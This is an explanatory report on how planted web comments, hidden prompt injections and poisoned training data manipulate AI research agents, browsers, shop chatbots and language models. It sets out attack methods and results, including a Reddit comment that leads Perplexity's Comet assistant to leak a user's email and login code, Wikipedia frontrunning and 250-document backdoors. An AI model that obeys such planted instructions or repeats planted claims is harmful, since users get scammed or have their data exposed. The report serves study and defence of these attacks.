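Some differences between topics are large enough to take seriously. A planted alternative to the American Automobile Association's roadside assistance appeared in every exposed STORM report, two-thirds of Co-STORM's and 45% of OmniThink's. An invented cryptocurrency appeared in none of STORM's, 30% of Co-STORM's and 22% of OmniThink's. The researchers suggest that another breakdown service belongs easily in a discussion of alternatives, while models are more sceptical of an unknown coin. They didn't test this explanation, but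 it would fit with AI companies training models to be careful about financial advice.

The form of the question may matter as well. In the vacuum cleaner comparison, Co-STORM mentioned planted products in 14% of exposed runs and STORM in 18%. When asked for the best brunch in Detroit, Co-STORM named the planted restaurant in 89% of exposed runs. A question about which of two named products is better leaves little room for a third, whereas a request for the best brunch can be answered with a list, and an invented restaurant can be added without displacing a real one.

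In the unaltered runs on the vacuum cleaner topic, OmniThink retrieved the same video for all 11 questions, which should have made it an ideal target, but the attack results show no exposed questions for OmniThink on that topic. The search results may have changed between the two sets of runs, or the test may have failed for some technical reason. Either way, a page that was retrieved every time in earlier runs won't necessarily be retrieved again.

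### The supplements test

After 404 Media reported that peptide sellers were posting in r/biohackers to influence AI answers, the Cornell team tested the attack on similar questions. They collected posts from supplement, peptide and biohacking subreddits in which people were deciding whether to take a compound with little good evidence behind it. A model turned each post into a question that someone might ask a research agent, producing 460 questions.

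The researchers used only Co-STORM, reading snippets. The planted text imitated a user who had been disappointed by the compound in the question and had switched to another one, which didn't exist. Co-STORM received the text for 99 of the 460 questions and named the invented compound in 46 reports:

21.5% exposure × 46.5% mention rate given exposure = 10% mention rate

Once Co-STORM had the planted text, it repeated that text almost as often as in the main test, but the overall rate was a third as high because exposure was much lower. These questions covered dozens of compounds and personal circumstances, so fewer of them led to the same pages. Exposure could be somewhat lower still for supplement questions in general, since questions that began as Reddit posts may be especially likely to bring up Reddit threads.

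Even a 10% rate matters here, because the agent is naming an untested substance to people who are deciding what to take. In the published example, Co-STORM's unaltered report summarised patient reviews of a real drug and said that 19% of users had found it less effective. The altered version went beyond mentioning the invented compound and falsely claimed, on the basis of one fictional comment, that some of these real patients had switched to it.

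### Why the three agents differ

Co-STORM simulates a discussion among several speakers and writes its report from a shared collection of sources. In the tests, every planted snippet that a search returned entered this collection, so Co-STORM's citation rate given exposure was 100%. This rate reflects the lack of a filter at that point and doesn't measure whether the comment was convincing to the model. The discussion runs for several turns, and a planted sentence that a speaker picks up in any one of them remains available for the report.

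STORM approaches each question from three perspectives, with three rounds of questions for each. It therefore runs more searches and retrieves more pages than the other two systems, which makes it the most likely to find the altered page. In the single-page test, its simulated experts cited the planted text in 72.5% of exposed runs.

OmniThink is the hardest system to influence once it has retrieved a planted comment, because it keeps only the three best-matching pieces of text for each section of the report. The model that writes the report never receives a comment that isn't among them. OmniThink selects text by relevance without checking whether it is true, so a false comment that closely matches the subject can still get through.

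The researchers rank Co-STORM as the most susceptible agent, which is correct for the mention rate given exposure. Over all runs, however, STORM had the highest mention rate in every version of the attack, because it searched widely. Wide searching usually helps an agent avoid depending on one bad source, but in these tests it also exposed STORM to the planted text more often.

### What the tests leave open

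GPT-4o-mini wrote all the reports. It dates from 2024 and was a cheap model even then, so the mention rates given exposure may be too high for current systems. The exposure rates depend less on the model because they come mostly from Google's ranking, although a better model might write different searches.

The simulation also starts at the search, so GeoStorm's comments were never moderated, filtered for spam or delayed until a crawler found them. If moderators removed half of an attacker's comments before Google indexed them, the overall rates would fall by about half. The researchers didn't test how long planted comments survive or how quickly the recurring pages change.

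The researchers also did not attack a commercial agent, since that would have meant planting false text on the live web. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of how AI search and research systems are attacked and defended, and found that none had tested poisoning of a commercial product from beginning to end.

Journalists have been more willing than academics to plant false content on the live web. Besides the hot-dog experiment, journalists working on a televised consumer-protection investigation in March 2026 invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Commercial systems can evidently be fooled,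 but a demonstration like this doesn't show how often.

### What commercial systems cite

Citations offer indirect evidence about commercial systems. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all with web search, 280 questions about the policies of political parties in the United States and Japan. They asked each model every question five times and collected all 4,200 answers on 4 September 2025.

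They then sorted the cited sites by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. They rated the barrier low for social platforms and personal websites, medium for news organisations and companies, and high for universities and governments. They put official party websites in a separate group. The scam PDFs on university and government sites suggest that outsiders can publish there more easily than the high rating implies.

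Low-barrier sites' share of citations ranged from 7.2% in OpenAI's answers about Japan to 30.9% in Gemini's answers about the United States. These figures aren't directly comparable with the Cornell figures, because low-barrier sites include personal websites as well as platforms for user-generated content.

Mochizuki and colleagues also compared the sentences in each answer with those on the cited pages. Answers tended to follow party websites closely and low-barrier pages more loosely. Systems may often cite a forum thread as extra support for something they took from elsewhere. That is mildly reassuring for political summaries, but less so for scams and promotions, because an answer can follow a page loosely and still repeat a product name or phone number from it.

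The same four researchers, three of whom work at the Tokyo company QueryLift, repeated the study in May 2026 with *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, which draws on 3,861 answers. Low-barrier sites now made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations in either country, but 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. The questions and the Gemini model had changed since the first study, so the lower figures aren't proof that the systems became more careful. The difference between the two models is consistent with the Cornell result, in which OpenAI's agent hardly ever cited UGC and Gemini's often did.

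The researchers also told the systems that the user was a conservative, a progressive or someone with no knowledge of politics. This barely changed the kinds of site the systems cited. If that holds for other subjects, an attacker doesn't need to tailor planted text to different groups of users.

A low citation rate for user-generated content isn't full protection, because not all planted content falls into that category. For example, the website and Substack post behind the invented deodorant Morrowen wouldn't count as user-generated content in the Cornell study.

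### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 test how current models respond to false pages, and their results appear to contradict each other. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, money, law and consumer technology. They replaced the first result or the first three of ten search results with invented pages, so the test assumed that an attacker could already reach the top of the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. The average across all 13 models was 13.4%.

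Bi and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, found much higher rates. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands to a closed collection of about 72,000 real web pages, then asked ten models 120 shopping questions. After exposure to the false pages, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 29.7% of cases when the pages only asserted the brand's merits, and in 51.6% when they added ratings, certificates and customer feedback. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 33.3% and 46.8%.

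The two studies used different models, but differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. Bi and colleagues counted any positive reference in the final answer, even a remark that a brand is "worth considering". They also asked ordinary shopping questions, which models may answer less cautiously than medical or legal ones.

A good score on one subject does not always carry over to another, even within one study. Chen and colleagues also tested recommendations for add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. GPT-5.4-mini, which was nearly perfect in the main test, and the larger GPT-5.5 together accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several sources seemed to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a real product in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. Its score of zero may partly reflect a reluctance to recommend anything unfamiliar, real or not.

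Chen and colleagues also found that repeating the same source made no difference, while adding sources that looked independent of one another steadily raised the success rate. With Gemini 3 Flash, three pages posing as different kinds of site succeeded 73% of the time, against 27% for one page posing as an official institution. These results help settle whether the many copies of a false number in the scam campaigns persuade a model or merely give it more chances to find one. Putting the same number on a university site, a book site and a video channel is therefore more effective than posting it three times in one place.

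Reasoning before answering appears to make models less likely to endorse invented brands. When Bi and colleagues turned reasoning on in two of their models, endorsements fell from 47.8% to 38.1% in one and from 50.3% to 34.2% in the other. GPT-4o-mini lacks this feature, which is another reason to expect somewhat lower rates from current models in the Cornell tests. But both newer studies planted whole pages, not comments in existing threads, so their figures can't replace Cornell's. Running GeoStorm again with a current model would be the most direct way to check whether the rates are lower.

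Luo and colleagues set a harder test, in which the attack succeeds only if the agent makes the planted product its top choice. In 3,520 simulated research runs, ordinary GEO text almost never succeeded. Text that introduced a made-up standard of comparison succeeded in 16 to 28% of reports. For example, a page promoting Velorn, the invented contract-cancelling firm, might claim that experts judge such services by their "exit-friction score". An agent that accepts this standard may then search for exit-friction scores. Because the attacker has created a data void, the search will return only pages that rank Velorn first.

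## Instructions to AI systems hidden in user-contributed text

Unlike the planted comments and pages in the previous section, which worked when a model accepted them as true, an indirect prompt injection works when a model follows its instructions, which can be unrelated to the user's request. A false phone number in a thread about Norvane, the invented internet provider, can mislead only people who want to contact Norvane. But an instruction in the same thread might direct an AI assistant to write nonsense or send the user's email address to a stranger.

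Hidden instructions can work because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved page as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to treat the page as information, but the model still has to identify which sentences are instructions from its user, and it can get this wrong.

The possible harm from a hidden instruction depends on what the AI system can do. If a chatbot can only write answers, an instruction can distort an answer, but so can a false fact, so a scammer who just wants the chatbot to repeat a phone number has little need for an instruction. Instructions are much more useful against an assistant that can read email, fill in forms or spend money. Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint made this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*: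 "A browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk".

### A Reddit comment and the Comet browser

Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can open pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a stranger's comment on Reddit could take control of this assistant. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

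In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to have an AI assistant summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader reveals it. The assistant read the instructions with the rest of the page and followed them. It gave away the user's email address and a one-time login code without another click from the user, which was enough for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account.

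Browsers normally prevent one website from reading what a user has open on another, and an attacker would ordinarily need a technical flaw in a website to get around this. In Comet, an attacker could do it with a few sentences of plain English, because the assistant moved between sites using the user's own logins.

Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the vulnerability appeared to be fixed, so Brave published its findings a week later. Chaikin and Sahib then added a note to their post saying that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

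In October, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet would also follow instructions in pale blue text on a yellow background if the user took a screenshot of the page and asked about it. Another AI browser, Fellou, partly resisted hidden instructions but could obey visible ones when a user simply asked it to open the page. Brave was building its own assistant and had a commercial interest in exposing rivals' flaws, but Perplexity acknowledged the first flaw. Both posts describe demonstrations by researchers, not attacks on real users.

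Repeated fixes may be normal for indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's AI security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it isn't a technical problem that a company solves once and leaves behind.

### Why a reader may not see the instruction

Anyone who can post a comment, a review or a job advertisement can include an instruction in it. Commenters usually can't change a page's design, but they may be able to hide text in other ways, such as behind a spoiler tag or as faint words in an image. Sites that let sellers and employers format their own listings may also allow tiny type or white letters on a white background. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found attackers inserting characters that take up no space on the screen. The characters break up a suspicious phrase so that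 a simple filter doesn't recognise it, while people see nothing odd and a language model can often still read it.

Attackers don't need to hide some instructions. A person skimming 200 reviews will probably miss a strange sentence in one of them or take it for a joke, but software that copies the page collects every review.

### What 1.2 billion web addresses contained

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the best count of these instructions. The study searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a single website).

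The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of them variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They found 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials and news articles. After reviewing all the matches, partly by hand and partly in groups of near-identical cases, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

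| Who added the instruction | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third parties whose content the site hosts, such as job postings | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and similar posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

Most of the instructions came from site operators addressing AI systems on their own websites. The operators put more than half of theirs in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display. Commenters can't add text to these headers.

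User comments contained only 1.8% of the instructions but accounted for 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28%. One operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages, while commenters tend to leave theirs one at a time on many sites. Job postings and other listings show the opposite pattern, with over 2,000 pages on just 25 hosts, though each page may have a different author.

Many of the instructions were written for purposes other than deceiving the public. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected computers, and sorted the combined 15,387 by purpose. Of these, 8,894 were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce junk such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were objections to the copying or reuse of a page's content, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. An employer, for example, might add a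 line to a job advertisement telling any AI system that writes an application to include a telltale phrase. Some instructions had more than one purpose.

Only 1,521 instructions were written to improve the reputation of a product, person or website, including 48 that promoted job candidates. Thirteen were written to obtain secrets, such as the private instructions a developer gives a chatbot. These totals combine every kind of author, so they don't show how many of the 220 user comments were malicious.

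### Why the count may miss large platforms

Common Crawl doesn't collect pages that require a login or block its crawler, so it leaves out most social media, including LinkedIn, Facebook and X. It probably also has little recent material from Reddit, which tightened its crawler rules in July 2024. Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages that the Cornell Tech agents retrieved, so the archive has the least material from the kind of site that matters most for this question. User comments made up 1.8% of the instructions the researchers found in the archive, but their share across the whole web could be much higher.

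The method can also miss instructions in languages other than English, instructions in images, and any wording that wasn't on the list. A website can show an instruction only to AI agents and serve Common Crawl a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound.

They also checked older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction. This is weak evidence of how long a planted comment survives, since site operators wrote most of the text and had no reason to remove it. In January 2026, the researchers revisited the instructions embedded in the pages' HTML elements and found that about a third had disappeared, some because a listing had expired or a form had changed.

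### What Google and security companies found in 2026

Google published its own survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. The survey included blogs, forums and comment sections, but Google left social media for a separate study.

Google found instructions to AI systems that were written as pranks, to promote businesses or to keep AI systems away. One site had an instruction meant to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Some authors only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Unit 42's article on prompt injection similarly opens with an instruction for AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article.

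Google saw only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gives is a website owner's experiment. It also found commands to delete a user's files but thought they were unlikely to work. Attackers had made little use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be a few cases or thousands.

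Unit 42 took a more alarming view in March 2026, writing that attackers were "actively" using the technique as a weapon. Its main example was a scam page for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement. Such a page shows that somebody expects AI systems to read it, but it doesn't show that any system has followed its instructions. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this has worked against an advertising checker in real use.

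The two accounts differ more in tone than in evidence. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, while Google sells AI products that people need to trust. Neither survey documents large losses, and both mainly cover what attackers have published, not what AI systems did after reading it.

The clearest recent campaigns used the attackers' own websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two that the security company Zscaler found. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers used search poisoning to move the sites up in search results and hid instructions in parts of the pages that people wouldn't see.

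An attacker who owns a site can hide text on it in any way they like. A comment on a popular thread, as in the Comet demonstration, offers fewer ways to hide text, but the attacker doesn't have to get a new site to rank highly in search results.

### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions they had found would work. They chose 100 different ones, each on a page where it had appeared, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. They gave each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and checked by hand whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of simply writing a summary.

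| Format of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all formats, models obeyed the instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for the three smallest models reading plain text. Larger models and models of undisclosed size obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format.

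A model that reads a page's HTML may be able to tell that a sentence is invisible on the page, or that it belongs to a comment in the code rather than to the article. Once software has reduced the page to plain text, the same sentence can look like something the page's author wanted everyone to read. Like HTML, the snapshots keep some information about the page's structure, but they may leave out some of the hidden text.

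The rate for HTML is low partly because some runs failed. Including the code makes pages much longer, and some exceeded the amount of text a model could read, so the model never wrote a summary. The researchers warn against counting these failures as resistance. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML only to about 1.4%, still well below the rate for plain text, so the failures probably don't explain most of the difference.

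The plain-text rate may be too low. Converting a page to text normally discards headers and technical comments, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the model in that format.

The two closed models, including GPT-5.4, pointed out the injected instruction in 25% of their runs, compared with 5% for the small models. In six runs, a model recognised the instruction but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

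These tests are a fair guide to what happens when a model summarises a page containing one of the crude instructions now on the web, but not to a planned attack on a particular product. The models had no email account or payment card to misuse, and many of the instructions asked for things, such as random numbers, that are obviously out of place in a summary. The instructions in the Comet demonstration, by contrast, were written for one browser and produced a result useful to the attacker.

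### Shop chatbots that read their own reviews

Instructions hidden on a website can reach the site's own chatbot as well as AI systems that visit from elsewhere. Many websites now have a chatbot, and small businesses often add one through a plugin that passes visitors' questions to a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 of these plugins and found them on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 web archive and on 17,474 in one from April 2025.

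Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from the website so that the chatbot could answer questions about it. They mostly removed the HTML and kept all the visible text, without separating the shop's product descriptions from its customers' reviews. If Norvane used such a plugin, customers' reviews of its routers would become part of the material its chatbot uses to answer questions.

The plugin keeps this text in a knowledge base, which the chatbot searches when a visitor asks a question. One planted review can therefore affect many later visitors who ask ordinary questions. If the shop deletes the review, the stored copy may remain until the plugin reads the site again.

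The shop's owner could also have trouble finding the cause. Only two of the affected plugins logged which stored text the chatbot had used. The rest logged the visitor's question and the chatbot's reply, although some owners could find the missing text in the model provider's records.

To see whether real chatbots were reading reviews, the researchers randomly chose 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. Without planting anything on the sites, the researchers asked these shops' chatbots about particular complaints, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

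Kaya and colleagues summarise this as about 13% of e-commerce websites, but every shop in the sample used the same chatbot plugin, so the figure can't describe online shops in general. Among the shops that displayed reviews, the proportion was over a third. It may have been higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot no more than five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. These chatbots could read an instruction in a review, but the result isn't evidence that anyone had planted one.

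The researchers built a chatbot with 35 product pages from Nalgene, a water bottle maker, to test the attack. They added a comment with instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the visitor the results. They tested the attack on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running each combination of settings ten times.

Much depended on how the chatbot presented the stored text to the model. Developers can label text by its source, and AI companies train models to give the developer's instructions the most authority and outside material the least. Seven of the plugins put website text, including reviews, under the label meant for the developer's instructions.

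When the test chatbot added stored text to the developer's instructions, the attack succeeded in 28 to 41% of runs on average, depending on the other settings. When it labeled the text as outside material instead, the average was 6 to 13%. These rates apply once the chatbot has retrieved the comment. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Newer models weren't always safer in the test. When the stored text was added to the developer's instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out the attack in seven to nine of every ten runs, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers suggest that more capable models are better at following instructions, including those an attacker has inserted among the developer's.

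Some of these chatbots can now do more than give a bad answer, because the most popular plugin began letting them use outside tools in February 2025. By April, the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them. Most could search the web or link to a booking calendar, but 42 used tools that the site's own developers had built. Tool descriptions leaked by chatbots suggested functions such as looking up orders and recovering passwords.

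Shops can reduce the risk by keeping reviews out of the knowledge base. The researchers built a program that finds the parts of a page where customers write, and tested it on three pages from each of ten shops. It found the right parts with one false alarm, for about five cents a page. Labeling outside text correctly would cost even less.

Kaya and colleagues told the developers of the two most widely used plugins about the danger from customer reviews, but neither had done anything about it when the study came out. Before that warning, one of the developers had already fixed a separate flaw, which let visitors forge a chatbot's conversation history, about two months after hearing of it.

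## Planted text that enters training data

After deleting a planted review, a shop can clear it from its chatbot by having the plugin read the site again. But a model trained on a planted comment holds no separate copy to delete, so its developer would have to discover the comment and then retrain the model.

Planted text can take months to reach an answer through training data. Suppose a stranger posts a false cancellation number for Norvane under a blog article. After a crawler copies the page, a developer converts the copy to plain text and filters out spam, duplicates and poor writing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the remaining text. Customers can ask the model about Norvane only after post-training, in which the developer uses example conversations and feedback to turn it into an assistant.

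A scammer who plants text for training doesn't know whether the filters kept the page or what the model learned from it. With retrieval, the scammer can ask a chatbot the relevant question the next day and reword the post if it didn't work. Scammers also change phone numbers often, so most planted numbers would be out of service before the model was released. Planting text in training data better suits people with longer-term aims, such as promoting a brand or a political view.

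If a model learns a planted claim during training, it can repeat the claim without searching or citing a source. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October 2026 advice column, raises this worry about a fake American think tank whose website published about a hundred reports in nine days. According to the column, an advertising firm built the site with money from the Israeli government. The column offers no evidence that any model has learned from the site, and a published page may not end up in a training dataset.

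### How many comments survive the filters

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, whose simulated comments the first section described, also estimates how many planted comments would reach a finished dataset. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they planted in copies of those pages, and 5.5% of what was left passed the filters:

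3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

An attacker could reach 0.13% of the documents in one open training dataset only by commenting on every page that has comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* compares this share with Wikipedia's, which is 0.067%.

The estimate understates the success rate of a smaller attack, because the attacker can skip pages without comments. Leaving out the first term, which accounts for those pages, gives a success rate of about 4%. An attacker would then need to post on roughly 6,300 pages to get 250 comments into the dataset, compared with about 190,000 pages chosen at random. Spam filters, login requirements and moderators would raise that number, and the researchers tested none of them on live sites. They also used only one set of filters.

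The filters mostly evaluated the page as a whole. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated commands but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

### Changing a page at the right moment

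Three years earlier, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for an attacker to avoid most of this guesswork.

The first, split-view poisoning, exploits datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. Many image datasets contain only the address and caption of each picture, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download the pictures again. Some of the domains expire after the list is published, and an attacker can buy one and put a different picture at the listed address.

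An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that had hosted some of the images. Researchers bought several expired domains from ten such datasets and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned, though they served no false pictures. In an offline test, they replaced 1,000 images, and the model trained on the altered data mislabelled the targeted picture 60% of the time.

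The second attack, frontrunning, requires only the ability to edit Wikipedia. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but AI developers usually train on a snapshot of the encyclopedia, which keeps whatever each article contained when it was copied. In 2022 the copying program started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make a false edit shortly before that time, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even if an editor corrected the article an hour later.

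Researchers estimated that well-timed edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Both attacks have fairly simple defences. A dataset's publisher can include a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. The publishers of six of the datasets added fingerprints after the researchers contacted them. This check also rejects pictures with harmless changes. In one dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online matched the originals. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day so that it can include editors' corrections. The researchers looked for signs that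 anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none.

### What 250 documents did

Getting text into a dataset matters only if it changes the model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment so far of whether planted text does so, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text.

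The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a rare code word called the trigger, then hundreds of random tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger and write normally otherwise. This kind of hidden response is called a backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. This evidence suggests that the number of documents matters more than the percentage, at least for simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

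250 Reddit posts may not be enough to teach a chatbot a false claim. The trigger was a string that people hardly ever write, so the training data contained almost no other examples of what should follow it. If the false claim were about a well-known company, accurate pages in the training data would contradict it. It is also much simpler for a model to learn to produce gibberish after a trigger than to learn a fact that it must recall when people ask about it in different words.

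The documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the 37-word comments in the computational propaganda study. Nobody has tested whether 250 short comments would have the same effect.

Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to be picked up by a crawler or get past a filter. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training data harder for a real attacker than writing enough of them. The researchers didn't put the models through realistic post-training either. In a smaller experiment, they trained a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the behavior.

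### How much a false belief takes

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave existing models extra training on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 false statements per country, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000, all eight models tested chose the false capital at least 95% of the time when asked directly.

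The models learned to repeat the false fact but didn't use it consistently elsewhere. In a guessing game, each model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a group of cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick a city. The program picked the false capital in only 3 to 21% of games.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. The passages made up 1.76% of the training text, about 11,000 times the 250 documents' share of the largest model's data.

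Some of these models retained the story about arrests but not the exact number. If that is typical, planting text in training data would work better for a smear or a rumour than for a scam, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

Researchers who implant false beliefs in models also use a lot of text. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes models trained to believe false claims, such as the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic medal. Half of the training mix was 10,000 documents written to implant these beliefs. The beliefs stopped getting stronger about a third of the way through training, so fewer documents might have been enough.

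Post-training can remove much of the bias that planted text creates. In the computational propaganda study, researchers planted text praising one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, which made up 0.001% of the training text. The largest poisoned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favored the promoted brand 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. Post-training reduced this gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. Smaller models generally kept more of the bias.

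Backdoors also fade when only a small share of the data is poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether triggers still worked after several stages of post-training. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. At 0.01% and below, it did so on at most 1.4% of prompts. The researchers trained only one model at each of the lower rates, so these figures are rough.

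All of these were laboratory tests, and none followed a comment from a live website into a commercial chatbot. They suggest that an ordinary advertiser who wants to change what a chatbot says would do better to plant text for it to retrieve than text for it to train on. Data voids, which are topics with little written about them, might be an exception.

### Reddit as training material

AI companies train on Reddit because it holds years of people explaining things to one another in everyday language. Google and OpenAI have paid for access to its data since 2024, under the agreements described earlier. Reddit's chief operating officer has called its comments "foundational" to training AI models, according to a Business Insider headline that Marketplace links to, though Reddit has an interest in saying so because it sells the data.

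A company that buys posts directly from Reddit doesn't depend on a public archive like Common Crawl, so the 0.13% estimate doesn't apply. The company could filter posts more easily if Reddit also supplied votes and records of which posts moderators had removed. Outsiders can't see which posts Google and OpenAI train on, how they filter them, or whether they drop a post that Reddit later deletes.

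Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, thinks AI companies will tolerate some planted text. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), he argues that the companies are running out of human writing and that a model can learn grammar, vocabulary and jargon even from a site with false posts.

### People who poison data on purpose

Some people plant falsehoods to spoil AI training. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is a free add-on for the forum software Discourse. It puts links to junk text on every page and hides them from human visitors. The forum's robots.txt file marks the junk text as off limits to crawlers, so only crawlers that ignore the file should collect it. AI developers' filters may well remove it afterwards.

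The best-known group of this kind is a subreddit created in January 2026, where members post absurd claims and pretend to believe them. They have advised people to water bricks to grow a house, and their favourite story is that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. AdNews calls the subreddit r/poison and reports 46,000 followers, but a Reddit spokesperson quoted in the same article calls it r/poisonai. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* also uses the name r/poisonai and reports 45,000 subscribers.

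In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary that falsely stated Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews says DuckDuckGo's model absorbed the story. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-summarised entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data", which could mean the story entered through training or retrieval.

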